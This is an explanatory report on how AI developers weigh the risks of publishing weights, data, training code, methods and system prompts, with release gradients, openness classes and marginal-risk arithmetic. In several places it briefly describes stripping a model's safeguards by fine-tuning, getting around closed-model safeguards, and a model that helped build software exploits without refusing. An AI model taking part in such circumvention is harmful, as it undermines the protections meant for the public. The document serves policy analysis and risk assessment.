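# Deciding which parts of an AI system to publish and which to keep secret: risk-based frameworks

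## What are the parts of an AI system, and how can each be shared?

Each stage of building an artificial intelligence (AI) model produces something that the developer can publish or keep secret, such as a collection of text, a program, a file of numbers or a test report. An artefact is any such product that the developer can share separately from the rest. For example, a company may let anyone download its model but keep the training data secret, or it may describe its safety tests at length without releasing anything that an outsider could run.

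Most artefacts are dual-use, meaning they are useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. Under a risk-based framework, the developer estimates how much a given artefact would help someone misuse AI or build a more capable system, and weighs that against the benefits of publishing it. To make this estimate, the developer first needs to know what the artefacts are and the ways to share them.

### From raw data to public service

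A company that trains a language model and offers it to the public as a chatbot begins by collecting text and writing software to clean it. The cleaned text is the training dataset. Anyone who receives the dataset can search it for private, biased or illegal content, and can train another model on it. Storage need not be an obstacle to sharing it. The Pile, a public collection of text that has contributed to many later models, takes up 1,346 gigabytes, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) counts it as relatively easy to host.

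The training code is the software, including its settings, that trains the model. A recipient who also has the dataset and enough computing power can use it to make a similar model, and even a recipient who lacks them can see how the developer approached training. The code draws on the developer's methods, which are the techniques and know-how its engineers have worked out. A method that materially improves AI systems is an algorithmic insight, whether an engineer publishes it, writes it into code or only remembers it. Methods are not tied to one model, so a recipient can apply them to a larger or quite different one.

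The main product of training is the weights, the many numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. One common alteration is fine-tuning, brief further training on new examples, which can adapt a model to a minority language or remove its safeguards. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, pointed out in its report on open weights that such changes typically take far less skill, money and computing power than training a new model.

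Developers often save more than one set of weights: checkpoints from partway through training, a base model, and an end-user model, which is the base model after further training to make it an assistant. A developer can publish one and not the others. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database that rates how open models are, lists the weights of the base model and the end-user model under separate headings, and does the same for their data.

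Running a model requires inference code, the program that loads its weights. A recipient who already has the weights can use the developer's inference code to run the model, often faster and more cheaply than with their own. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The release includes improvements to memory management, communication between chips and task scheduling, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026).

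A chatbot also has a system prompt, which is text that the company places ahead of every conversation to tell the model how to behave, and it may have filters that block or rewrite messages on their way in and out. Anyone who receives the system prompt learns what the company has asked the model to do, and can copy the instructions or look for ways around them. Outsiders seldom see the prompt, and White, Haddad and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Model Openness Framework* that developers disclose little about their guardrails or about whether they alter prompts and outputs. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that passes text through a hidden procedure, which may include several models and other processing. A researcher who studies such a system cannot be sure what produced its answers.

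The company tests the model before launch. Anyone who has the test results can compare the model with others and judge the company's claims. If they also have the test questions and evaluation code, they can rerun the tests. The documentation usually includes a technical report, a model card (a short account of what the model is for, how it performs and what its risks are) and a data card, which describes a dataset in the same way. Customers can use these documents to tell whether the model suits a given purpose, though rivals may also find clues in them for copying it.

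A running AI service accumulates records of what people typed, what the model answered, and which answers they liked. Someone given these records could study how people use and misuse the model, or train a new model on the conversations, but would also hold a lot of private information. Companies have mostly kept these records to themselves, though several have begun to release some usage data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts guided.

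### The gradient of release

There are many options between keeping an AI system secret and publishing it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the standard classification of these options, placing systems from 2018 to 2022 on six levels according to how their developers first released them.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing they can use, and sometimes no news that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
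| Gradual or staged | More access at each step over a planned period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Answers through a website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A channel through which their own software can send requests | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | A copy of the weights, but not every other part | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every part, without restriction on who may have it | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

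The more openly a system is released, the more thoroughly outside researchers can examine it and the less control the developer has over what people do with it. Solaiman describes this conflict as one about power as well as safety, because closed release limits some harms but leaves decisions about a widely used technology to a few rich companies.

Staged release differs from the other levels in this list because it describes timing, while they describe what outsiders have at a given moment. The developer publishes in steps and leaves time between them to test and observe, so that problems can show up before the next step. Each step may release a larger model or reach a wider group of users. Solaiman warns that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, which is a long time for a commercial developer to wait.

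Structured access means letting chosen users work with an artefact under conditions, without giving them an unrestricted copy. Solaiman mentions it under API access rather than making it a separate level. It works best there because the developer can see what each user does, limit the number of requests and close an account. Data can be shared in the same way. *Beyond Release* gives the example of the ROOTS tool, which offers certain functions on a dataset through an API. Conditions are much harder to enforce on a download, because even if a developer admits only approved researchers, any of them can pass the file to a colleague. Solaiman therefore calls such gating technically unreliable, though still a barrier.

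API access does not fully protect a model either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* splits it into two levels, because some companies let customers fine-tune a model through the API without seeing its weights. This fine-tuning can sometimes override the model's safeguards, and Solaiman and colleagues note in *Beyond Release* that customers may do this unintentionally.

The parts of a single product can also sit at different points on the gradient, so calling the whole product "open" or "closed" leaves out most of how it is shared. A company may publish the model card, offer the model through a hosted service, and keep the training data private. NTIA gives the example of a developer that publishes a base model and then builds a closed consumer service on top of it.

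### Available is not the same as usable

The gradient shows what a developer has made available, but not who can use it in practice. *Beyond Release*, by Solaiman and colleagues, divides practical access into resourcing (the hardware and money a user needs), technical usability (the skill a user needs, and the tools and interfaces that reduce that need) and utility (whether what was released serves the user's purpose, for instance by working in the user's language).

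The resources needed to run a model can alone keep most people from using it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was among the best downloadable models in early 2025. Running even a compressed version on one's own machines took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or roughly $200,000 before the cost of servers. Running it at its original precision cost about $300,000, and DeepSeek's V3 needed processors worth some $256,000. These figures are rough and date quickly, but at such prices an individual could download either model and be unable to use it, while anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI did not release.

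However, users don't have to buy expensive hardware. They can rent processors by the hour or pay another company to run the model. *Beyond Release* lists Llama 3.1 at $5 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $16 per million of output. Developers also make smaller versions of their models. For example, DeepSeek trained compact models to imitate its larger R1 model, and some of them run on a personal computer. High hardware costs therefore delay the use of published weights and limit who can use them, but it would be a mistake to rely on these costs as a safeguard.

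One artefact can change how usable another is. DeepSeek's inference code for Ascend chips contains no new model, but it makes existing weights more practical for anyone who owns those chips. Ranking the parts by risk is harder as a result, because an artefact that looks minor alone may matter a lot to someone who already has the others.

### Why "open-weight" does not mean "open source"

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public. The weights let people run and modify the model but do not show how the developer made it. Companies and journalists often call such models "open source", which is misleading because programmers use that term for software whose code anyone may inspect, change and pass on.

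The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. As *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) summarises it, a system qualifies if its developer releases the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it, all under open-source licences. Most downloadable models do not meet this definition.

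White and colleagues offer a finer measure. Their Model Openness Framework lists 17 components of a model and sorts releases into three classes, numbered so that Class I is the most complete:

- **Class III, Open Model.** The developer releases the architecture (the design of the network), the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card. Recipients can use, fine-tune and redistribute the model, and build products on it.
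- **Class II, Open Tooling.** The developer adds the code for training, inference and evaluation, and the test data. Recipients can now follow the training process and check the benchmark scores.
- **Class I, Open Science.** The developer adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, checkpoints from during training and a full research paper. Recipients can audit the model from end to end and produce a similar one.

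To qualify for a class, a release must include every component the class requires, each under an open licence. Training datasets are an exception and can carry any licence. This test is stricter than the gradient. Solaiman counts BLOOM, a multilingual model from a collaboration of over 1,000 researchers, as fully open, but White and colleagues do not count it as open at all because its licence forbids certain uses.

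DeepSeek-R1, which brought its Chinese developer worldwide attention in January 2025, is a popular release that falls well short of the top class. DeepSeek put the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and described the training in more detail than usual. But it did not release the training data, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes, and that rules out Class I. Class II requires the training code, and according to the European Open Source AI Index, very little is known about DeepSeek's source code. On these facts, R1 fits Class III at most. *MultiFinBen* (2025), a set of financial tests for language models, applied the framework to the models it tested and placed most in Class III and only one in Class II.

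The framework has two gaps when used for decisions about risk. It covers models but not services, so its components don't include system prompts or usage records. It also treats more complete publication as better, whatever the model can do. That is reasonable for a scale designed to promote open science, but it means that a high class is not evidence that a release was wise.

### GPT-2 and the problem of taking things back

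The best-known staged release was that of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes and feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. In February 2019 it published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (another word for weights). It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

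*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the intervals for research. OpenAI gave four outside institutions early access, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface, to study matters such as bias, misuse by extremists and the detection of machine-written text. Its staff also watched online forums where they expected misuse to begin, and found some discussion of misuse, little technical understanding and no large-scale abuse. This was decent evidence about amateurs, but OpenAI acknowledged that it was much weaker evidence about governments and organised criminals, who do not plan in public.

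While OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2 model, a student in Munich replicated it but decided not to publish the result, and a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that it could be done. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, since it had already described the model and released smaller versions. Because the method was public, withholding the weights gave much less protection.

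OpenAI could proceed in steps because a developer can always publish later what it withholds today. Once people have downloaded a set of weights, however, the developer cannot recall the copies, and deleting the file from websites deters only casual users. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. A company that hosts its own model can fix a fault for all users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only offer a new version and hope that people adopt it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this position the "irreversibility dilemma". Developers also cannot take back a dataset that others have copied or a method that others have read, although this does not matter for harmless material such as a data card.

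This asymmetry favours caution when the risks are uncertain, but a withheld artefact may not stay secret. Rivals may reproduce it, as they did with GPT-2, or someone may leak it. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

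## What makes one part riskier to publish than another?

Few people could have trained GPT-2 themselves, so for most the weights were the part that mattered, but a university group with enough computing power could do nearly as well with the published method. The risk of publishing a part of an AI system therefore depends on what it lets people do, what else they need to do it, whether anyone can monitor how they use it, how long it stays useful, and how soon they would have had it anyway.

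Irreversibility is not on this list, because it applies to weights, datasets and methods alike and so does little to separate them.

### Five properties

An artefact conveys capability if it lets someone do what they could not do before. A weight file conveys a great deal, because it gives the recipient everything the model can do, while a data card conveys almost nothing. Capability in dangerous fields matters more here than general quality. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that if a model let unskilled people do the weapons-related work that now takes a PhD in virology, the number of people able to do it would rise from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, and it assumes that lack of knowledge is the main thing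 stopping unskilled people from doing this work.

Most artefacts are of little use on their own. The recipient may also need computing power, data or skill, and the harder these are to get, the fewer people can use what is released. A training method, for example, requires a dataset, a budget and engineers who can make it work. Code may depend on libraries (supporting software) that exist only inside the developer's company. Solaiman and colleagues describe code without its libraries as largely unrunnable, so publishing it is of little help to others, at least until someone rebuilds what is missing.

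On a hosted service, some uses leave a trail that the developer can follow. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer detect abuse or trace it to its source, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The developer also loses control over labelling. A hosted image generator can add a hidden mark to every picture it makes, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the mark out.

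Artefacts also differ in whether they carry over to later models. A company writes a system prompt for one product and may replace it within weeks. The transformer, a neural network design from Google, has lasted much longer. Meta used it for Llama, and DeepSeek built some of its models on Llama, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026).

Publishing something adds little risk if others are about to find it anyway. If a rival will announce the same method next month, publishing it today makes it available only a month earlier. A hospital's patient records are at the other extreme, since nobody else could come up with them independently. How soon others will find the same thing is probably the hardest property to judge, because developers seldom know what their rivals have already found.

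All five properties concern uplift, so they don't cover the harm an artefact can do simply by being public. Publishing those patient records would seriously wrong the patients even if they taught a model very little. A developer has to check for this kind of harm separately.

### How existing schemes order the parts

Solaiman, whose gradient of release describes how widely a developer shares a system, also sorted a system's parts into three groups. The first is the model itself, meaning the weights and any means of querying or adapting them. The second contains components for risk analysis, such as training data, evaluation results and information about the workers who rated the model's answers. The third contains components for replication, namely the technical paper, the training code, its settings and measurements collected during training. Solaiman describes the replication components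 as high risk for misuse because people can adapt them for harmful uses.

The groups overlap, as Solaiman acknowledges. Rebuilding the same model requires its original training data, which is in the group for risk analysis. A developer who published everything in that group for accountability would therefore also give others something they need to replicate the model.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, argued that code is more dangerous to share than papers or data, because it is hard to reconstruct working code from them. A paper on a neural network, for example, may leave out much of the tuning that made it work. Krakovna also suggested that a developer could publish the code that defines the system's goal and withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it, so that the public could check the goal without being able to run the system. Krakovna was writing about a future AI with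 general human-level abilities, and imagined that anyone with the code and enough computing power could run it. In today's language models, most of the ability is in the weights, which Krakovna did not list. It has also become easier to turn a paper into working code, now that AI models write so much code.

Nobel, an engineer, and Rozenshtein and Sharma, both law professors, divide AI into eight components. They ask how opening each one affects safety, innovation, democratic control and national security, and find benefits and drawbacks in all four areas. The table lists some of the main ones.

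| Component | What opening it can do for the public | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (chips, data centres and power) | Lets more people build and test models | Rival states catch up faster |
| Data | Lets researchers find gaps, bias and illegal images | Private records and copyrighted work get out |
| Source code | Lets others check and repeat the training | A company looks open while it holds back everything else that rivals need |
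| Model weights | Spares start-ups and researchers the cost of training | People strip out the safeguards, and rival states save years of work |
| System prompts | Reveals misguided hidden instructions | Users learn how to game them |
| Operational controls and records (filters, documentation, logs) | Helps investigators find out why a system failed | Attackers learn its blind spots |
| Applications | Lets outsiders build and compare safety layers | Criminals get ready-made tools for misuse on a large scale |
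| Labour | Lets engineers change jobs, start rival firms and raise alarms | Standards become uneven, and economic espionage gets easier |

Two of the eight, compute and labour, are resources a recipient needs to use an artefact, rather than artefacts themselves. Nobel and colleagues include them because they are writing for policymakers, who can influence the supply of chips and engineers as well as what companies publish.

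Nobel and colleagues do not rank the parts overall, because they regard openness as good or bad only in relation to a purpose. On safety, they consider weights the most acute risk because nobody can withdraw them once they are published. They add that filters and detection tools become easier to evade once attackers can study them. The messaging service Signal, which publishes much of its other code, keeps its spam detection secret for this reason.

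Their account of the safety risks leaves out training code, which Solaiman lists among the components with a high risk of misuse. This is partly because their scheme has no single category for a training method. It classes the technical report that describes the method as an operational record, the program that carries it out as source code, and the engineer who remembers it as labour. Each piece looks fairly harmless on its own. They treat the movement of engineers between companies mainly as a benefit, noting that many people credit Silicon Valley's growth to California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements. Someone trying to protect a method would see the same job change as a leak. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), counts such know-how among the most strategically valuable assets in AI.

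These orderings conflict largely because they focus on different harms. Weights come first if the concern is that criminals will strip the safeguards from an existing model, but training code and methods move up the ranking if the concern is that someone will build a new model outside anyone's control.

Scales of openness, such as the Model Openness Framework, rank releases by how complete they are, which does not show how dangerous they are. GPT-J, an early language model, is fully open on Solaiman's gradient. DeepSeek-R1 is far more capable but would sit one level lower because DeepSeek did not release the training data. Criminals used GPT-J to build WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails, but a criminal choosing between the two models today would surely take R1. Tse and colleagues avoid this problem by applying their framework only to open-weight models whose abilities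 in risky fields approach the frontier, however complete the release.

### A weight file against half a page

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model and, in the process, finds a trick that halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of quality. The weight file might take up more than a terabyte, as DeepSeek's V3 does, while a description of the trick fits on half a page. Amodei has said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* (2025). Would it be riskier to publish the weights or the trick?

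On the day of release, the weight file conveys far more capability, because whoever downloads it has a frontier model. The half page gives its reader no model, but it makes any later training more efficient, so a laboratory about to spend $1 billion could get a model that would otherwise have cost $2 billion. Amodei estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year as methods improve. At that pace the cost halves every six months, so the trick is worth roughly six months of the whole industry's progress. The estimate is rough, and Amodei was using it to argue for controls on chip exports, but even half that effect would be large for half a page of text.

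Using the weights also takes very different resources from using the trick. Someone with the weights needs expensive hardware, bought or rented, but need not know how to train a model. Someone with the trick needs a dataset, training code, engineers and a large budget, and may also need the tuning details that a half-page description leaves out, as Krakovna noted about papers. Amodei argues that however cheap training becomes, more chips still produce a better model. The trick is therefore most useful to the few organisations that already have a lot of chips, and useless to someone who will never train a model.

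Model weights and training methods are both hard to track once published, though weights leave more traces. Meta reported in April 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models 1.2 billion times. Download counts indicate how far weights have spread, though not what people did with them, and altered copies sometimes turn up on public websites. A training method leaves almost nothing to count, so if a rival's training costs fall, outsiders can only guess why.

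The trick stays useful longer than the weights. At Amodei's rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $25 million to match after one year and about $6 million after two, so the advantage of holding its weights shrinks quickly. The trick can help with each new model until a design change makes it obsolete. Old weights do not become harmless, however, because a model that can help with a dangerous task can still do so after better models appear.

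There is an estimate of how soon others would produce comparable weights. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average, a figure that Nobel and colleagues cite. On that basis, publishing a frontier model's weights gives the public something it would otherwise have had about three months later, though the average may be a poor guide to an unusually large advance. There is no comparable figure for methods, because outsiders can't tell when a secret was discovered. Amodei did say that DeepSeek had produced the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American companies, which suggests that competent rivals often find equivalent tricks themselves. If so, much of the value of a $100 million secret may come from a short-lived lead.

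The weight file is more dangerous if the worry is misuse in the coming months, because many more people could use it. If the worry is a race to build more capable systems, the half page is more dangerous, because it helps the organisations best able to build them and keeps helping them with each new model.

### When two releases combine

A model's weights and a technique for altering them can pose more risk together than either does alone. Fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, according to Solaiman and colleagues. That requires about 41 Nvidia H100 processors, which cost around $1 million at the early-2025 price, whereas a compressed version of the model can run on eight. Low-rank adaptation makes fine-tuning much cheaper because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights alone. The technique is useless without a model, but someone who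 has both can adapt the model, or remove its safeguards, on a far smaller budget.

An artefact can also add risk by letting people without technical skill use a model. Using the raw weights of an image generator takes some technical knowledge, but an app with a text box and a button removes that need, even though the app itself contains no AI. Developers have built such apps on image models to produce fake sexual pictures of real people, and Solaiman and colleagues report that minors have been among both the users and the victims. Someone who assessed the app's software alone would have found little to object to.

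The risk of releasing two artefacts together can be greater than the sum of their separate risks, so the order of release matters. If a group needs a dataset, training code and a method to rebuild a model, and two of these are already public, then publishing the third gives the group everything it needs, even if the third is the least risky by itself. A developer who judges each artefact separately could approve all of them without noticing that together they allow others to rebuild the model.

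Releases can also overlap, so that the second adds less than it would have alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights reveal some of the methods behind them. A developer who publishes the weights but keeps the method secret has therefore already disclosed part of the method.

Often no single developer controls all the parts of an AI system. Apple optimised Stable Diffusion to run on its own devices, which made another company's published weights more useful to people who owned those devices. Nobel and colleagues call such effects "cascading openness". They also describe the reverse, in which one closed component, such as scarce computing power, limits what people can do with the open ones. They doubt that anyone can predict every interaction, because companies respond to one another's releases. A developer can still compare each planned release with what is already public and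 what it expects to publish next. It can also revisit earlier judgements when something new comes out, though it cannot withdraw what it has already released.

### Does the order depend on who receives it?

A critic could object that no such ranking can work, because the order of the artefacts changes with who receives them. A man who wants to harass a former partner gains most from a small image model with an easy app. He could not run a frontier model's weights on his laptop or make use of the half-page trick. A large rival laboratory would have little interest in the app but might pay a great deal for the trick. A spammer might want only the filter's rules.

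Tse and colleagues accept much of this. They expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. They also make the source of the threat one of four things to assess, along with the setting in which people use the model, the capability it provides and society's resilience.

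Because of this objection, developers can't rank every artefact in a single list from most to least dangerous, but they can still rank many pairs. One artefact clearly outranks another if it is at least as risky in the hands of every plausible recipient and riskier in the hands of some. By this test, a frontier weight file outranks its data card, and a complete training recipe outranks one paragraph of it. Neither the weight file nor the half-page trick outranks the other. To order them, the developer has to decide which recipients and harms worry it most, which is partly a value judgement that measurement can't settle.

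Anyone can obtain a published artefact, including harassers, spammers and rival laboratories, so the developer has to consider the worst that any of them might do with it and cannot rely on the typical user being harmless. Recipients can also help one another. Tse and colleagues point out that once one group has removed a model's safeguards, it can pass the altered version on to people who could never have made the change themselves. Those people still need hardware to run the model, but they don't need the first group's expertise.

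## What is marginal risk, and how is it estimated?

The marginal risk of an artefact is the risk that publishing it adds, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is what people could do with existing models, tools and public information if the developer did not publish the artefact. For example, a criminal who uses a developer's published weights might have managed just as well with a search engine or a model that someone else had already published.

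Absolute risk is the total amount of risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, explain why marginal risk is usually easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating how likely one is. Comparing two situations takes less evidence. For example, a developer can give one group of people an AI model and another group only a web browser, and see which gets further with a task.

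### Six steps, applied to a cyberattack

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of publishing weights, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. One threat they analysed was the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit.

The first step is to identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to state-backed groups, who would use a model to search programs for flaws. Kapoor and colleagues treat writing malware as a separate threat that needs its own analysis, because researchers who combine the two end up arguing about different things.

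The next step is to assess the existing risk. Attackers already have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Attackers also had automated tools long before language models. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks, and anyone can download Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether a network can be broken into.

The third step covers existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, so that one flaw does not expose everything. They search for flaws with the same tools attackers use and fix what they find, and many pay outsiders to report flaws.

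The analyst then looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open-weight model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear what those tools ran on. Closed models were not obviously safer. When Kapoor and colleagues showed the same faulty code to ChatGPT and to the open-weight Llama 2, both found the flaw. The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse, but a criminal's request to find flaws in a program looks much like a request from the program's owner.

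The fifth step is to judge how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Language models had already helped a popular fuzzer test more code, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

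They concluded that the marginal risk was low. For fake sexual images of real people, they followed the same six steps and reached the opposite conclusion. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but open-weight image models let someone without skill make one of a specific person on a laptop or even a phone. There were already documented victims, and good defences were hard to find. Because an open-weight model can add little to one threat and a lot to another, a developer has to go through the steps separately for each.

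The conclusion about cyberattacks is dated, because it depended on what models could do in early 2024. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, CAISI gave the model a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that repairs it, and asked it to build the most powerful attack it could. The model earned 21.4% of the available marks (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Exploiting a known flaw is a different task from finding a new one, and the result doesn't show that criminals are using the model for attacks. Still, anyone who repeated the fourth step today would have much more evidence to consider than a few advertisements on the dark web.

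### Gaps in the earlier research

Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to check one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse: targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The analysis was incomplete in six of the seven studies.

The study on biological weapons, for instance, clearly defined the threat as untrained people obtaining a virus that could cause a pandemic, but it did not compare the model's help with what those people could find on the internet. The study on disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write. It did not examine the cost of spreading propaganda through fake accounts that escape detection, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably much larger.

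The exception was the study on child sexual abuse material. It measured the baseline and found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums it examined. It also traced most of the computer-generated images to Stable Diffusion and its offshoots, whose weights are public, and reviewed the available defences and their weaknesses.

This finding describes the evidence in 2024 and is easy to overinterpret. Seven studies is a small sample, and Kapoor and colleagues included studies whether or not they compared open models with anything else. They stress that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, although it does not by itself demonstrate added risk. It also does not demonstrate that the added risk is small. A developer who waits for proof of misuse will get it only after publication, when it is too late to withdraw the weights. Worst-case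 testing can provide some evidence before publication.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps are not a complete method for deciding on a release. The steps provide no way to weigh the benefits of publishing against the risk, and they cover only threats that someone has already thought of. They can also show that several companies need to act together, such as a model's developer and a social media platform that could both limit fake images, but the steps give neither company a reason to do so.

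The steps also work for artefacts other than weights, though less neatly. A published training method can cause harm only after a laboratory uses it to train a model and someone misuses that model, so the analyst has to estimate each link in that chain, usually with very little data.

### The arithmetic

For a threat that consists of separate attempts, such as break-ins, the comparison comes down to one line:

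*added expected harm = attempts × (chance of success with the artefact − chance of success without it) × harm per success*

In an invented example, criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 20 times a year, and 1% of the attempts succeed. A developer is thinking of publishing a model that would raise the success rate to 3%. That increase of two percentage points would add 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 successful attacks a year, or two every five years. If each success costs its victims $5 million, the added expected harm is $2 million a year.

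Now suppose that another developer will publish an equivalent model in five months anyway. After that, criminals would succeed 3% of the time whatever the first developer had decided, so its release adds harm for only five months. That comes to 0.4 × 5/12, or about 0.17 extra successful attacks. If nobody else would have published an equivalent, the release would add two successful attacks over five years, so the estimate can differ twelvefold depending on the developer's guess about its rivals.

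Marginal risk should be estimated as an amount of harm, not a percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, the tripled success rate in the invented example may hardly matter if the harm is very rare and minor.

The formula also treats the number of attempts and the harm per success as fixed, but a model that makes attacks easier may attract more attackers or let them go after richer victims. If the success rate rose from 1% to 3% and attempts rose from 20 to 30 a year, successful attacks would go from 0.2 to 0.9 a year. That is an increase of 0.7, compared with 0.4 if attempts had stayed at 20. If each success also did twice as much damage, total harm would be nine times as high as before. In such cases the analyst has to calculate total harm with and without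 the artefact and take the difference.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack. They divided each risk into the number of attackers, each attacker's attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. They first estimated these factors for a world in which attackers use little or no AI. Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how they drew these baseline figures from historical frequencies, incident reports and past cases, then had a specialist review them.

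To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how the numbers for one kind of attack would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For all nine kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues also had language models act as experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. A computer then drew thousands of combinations from the ranges of estimates to produce a range for the total harm.

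In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of the time raised the expected harm. None of the four factors (number of attackers, number of attempts, chance of success and damage) was mainly responsible. AI sometimes increased the number of attempts and sometimes made them more likely to succeed, so an analyst who looked only at the success rate would have missed much of the effect. The experts disagreed far more about the other three factors than about the chance of success, and the simulated experts often predicted smaller increases than the human ones.

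Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. They think such numbers are mainly useful for helping experts find out exactly where they disagree, which is hard when one expert calls a risk "moderate" and another calls it "serious". Their results also compare AI with almost no AI, which is not the comparison a developer needs when deciding whether to publish one more model.

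### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can matter as much as anything the developer measures. In the invented example, attackers had a 1% chance of success without the new model. Suppose that figure was for people with only a web browser, and that attackers do somewhat better with the AI models they can already use. The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows how much the same release adds under three baselines.

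| What attackers would use otherwise | Chance of success without the new model | Chance with it | Extra successes a year, from 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1% | 3% | 0.4 |
| Closed models, whose safeguards sometimes fail | 2% | 3% | 0.2 |
| The best open-weight model already public | 2.5% | 3% | 0.1 |

All three rows are correct, but they measure risk against different baselines. The first measures how much AI has added to what attackers could do with a search engine. The last measures what this release would change, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to publish. A developer that wants its release to look harmless will also prefer the last, and readers can't interpret a developer's figure unless it states which baseline it used, which many developers don't do. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews AI companies'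 safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with the technology of about 2023 or with the riskiest models already available.

The comparison with closed models is the hardest because it involves control as well as capability. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, since users can sometimes get around its safeguards. If they can do so easily, publishing an equally capable model adds less risk. Safeguards can also be uneven. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but in ten tasks that involved building attacks on software and stated no bad intent, it never refused to help. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps control of them.

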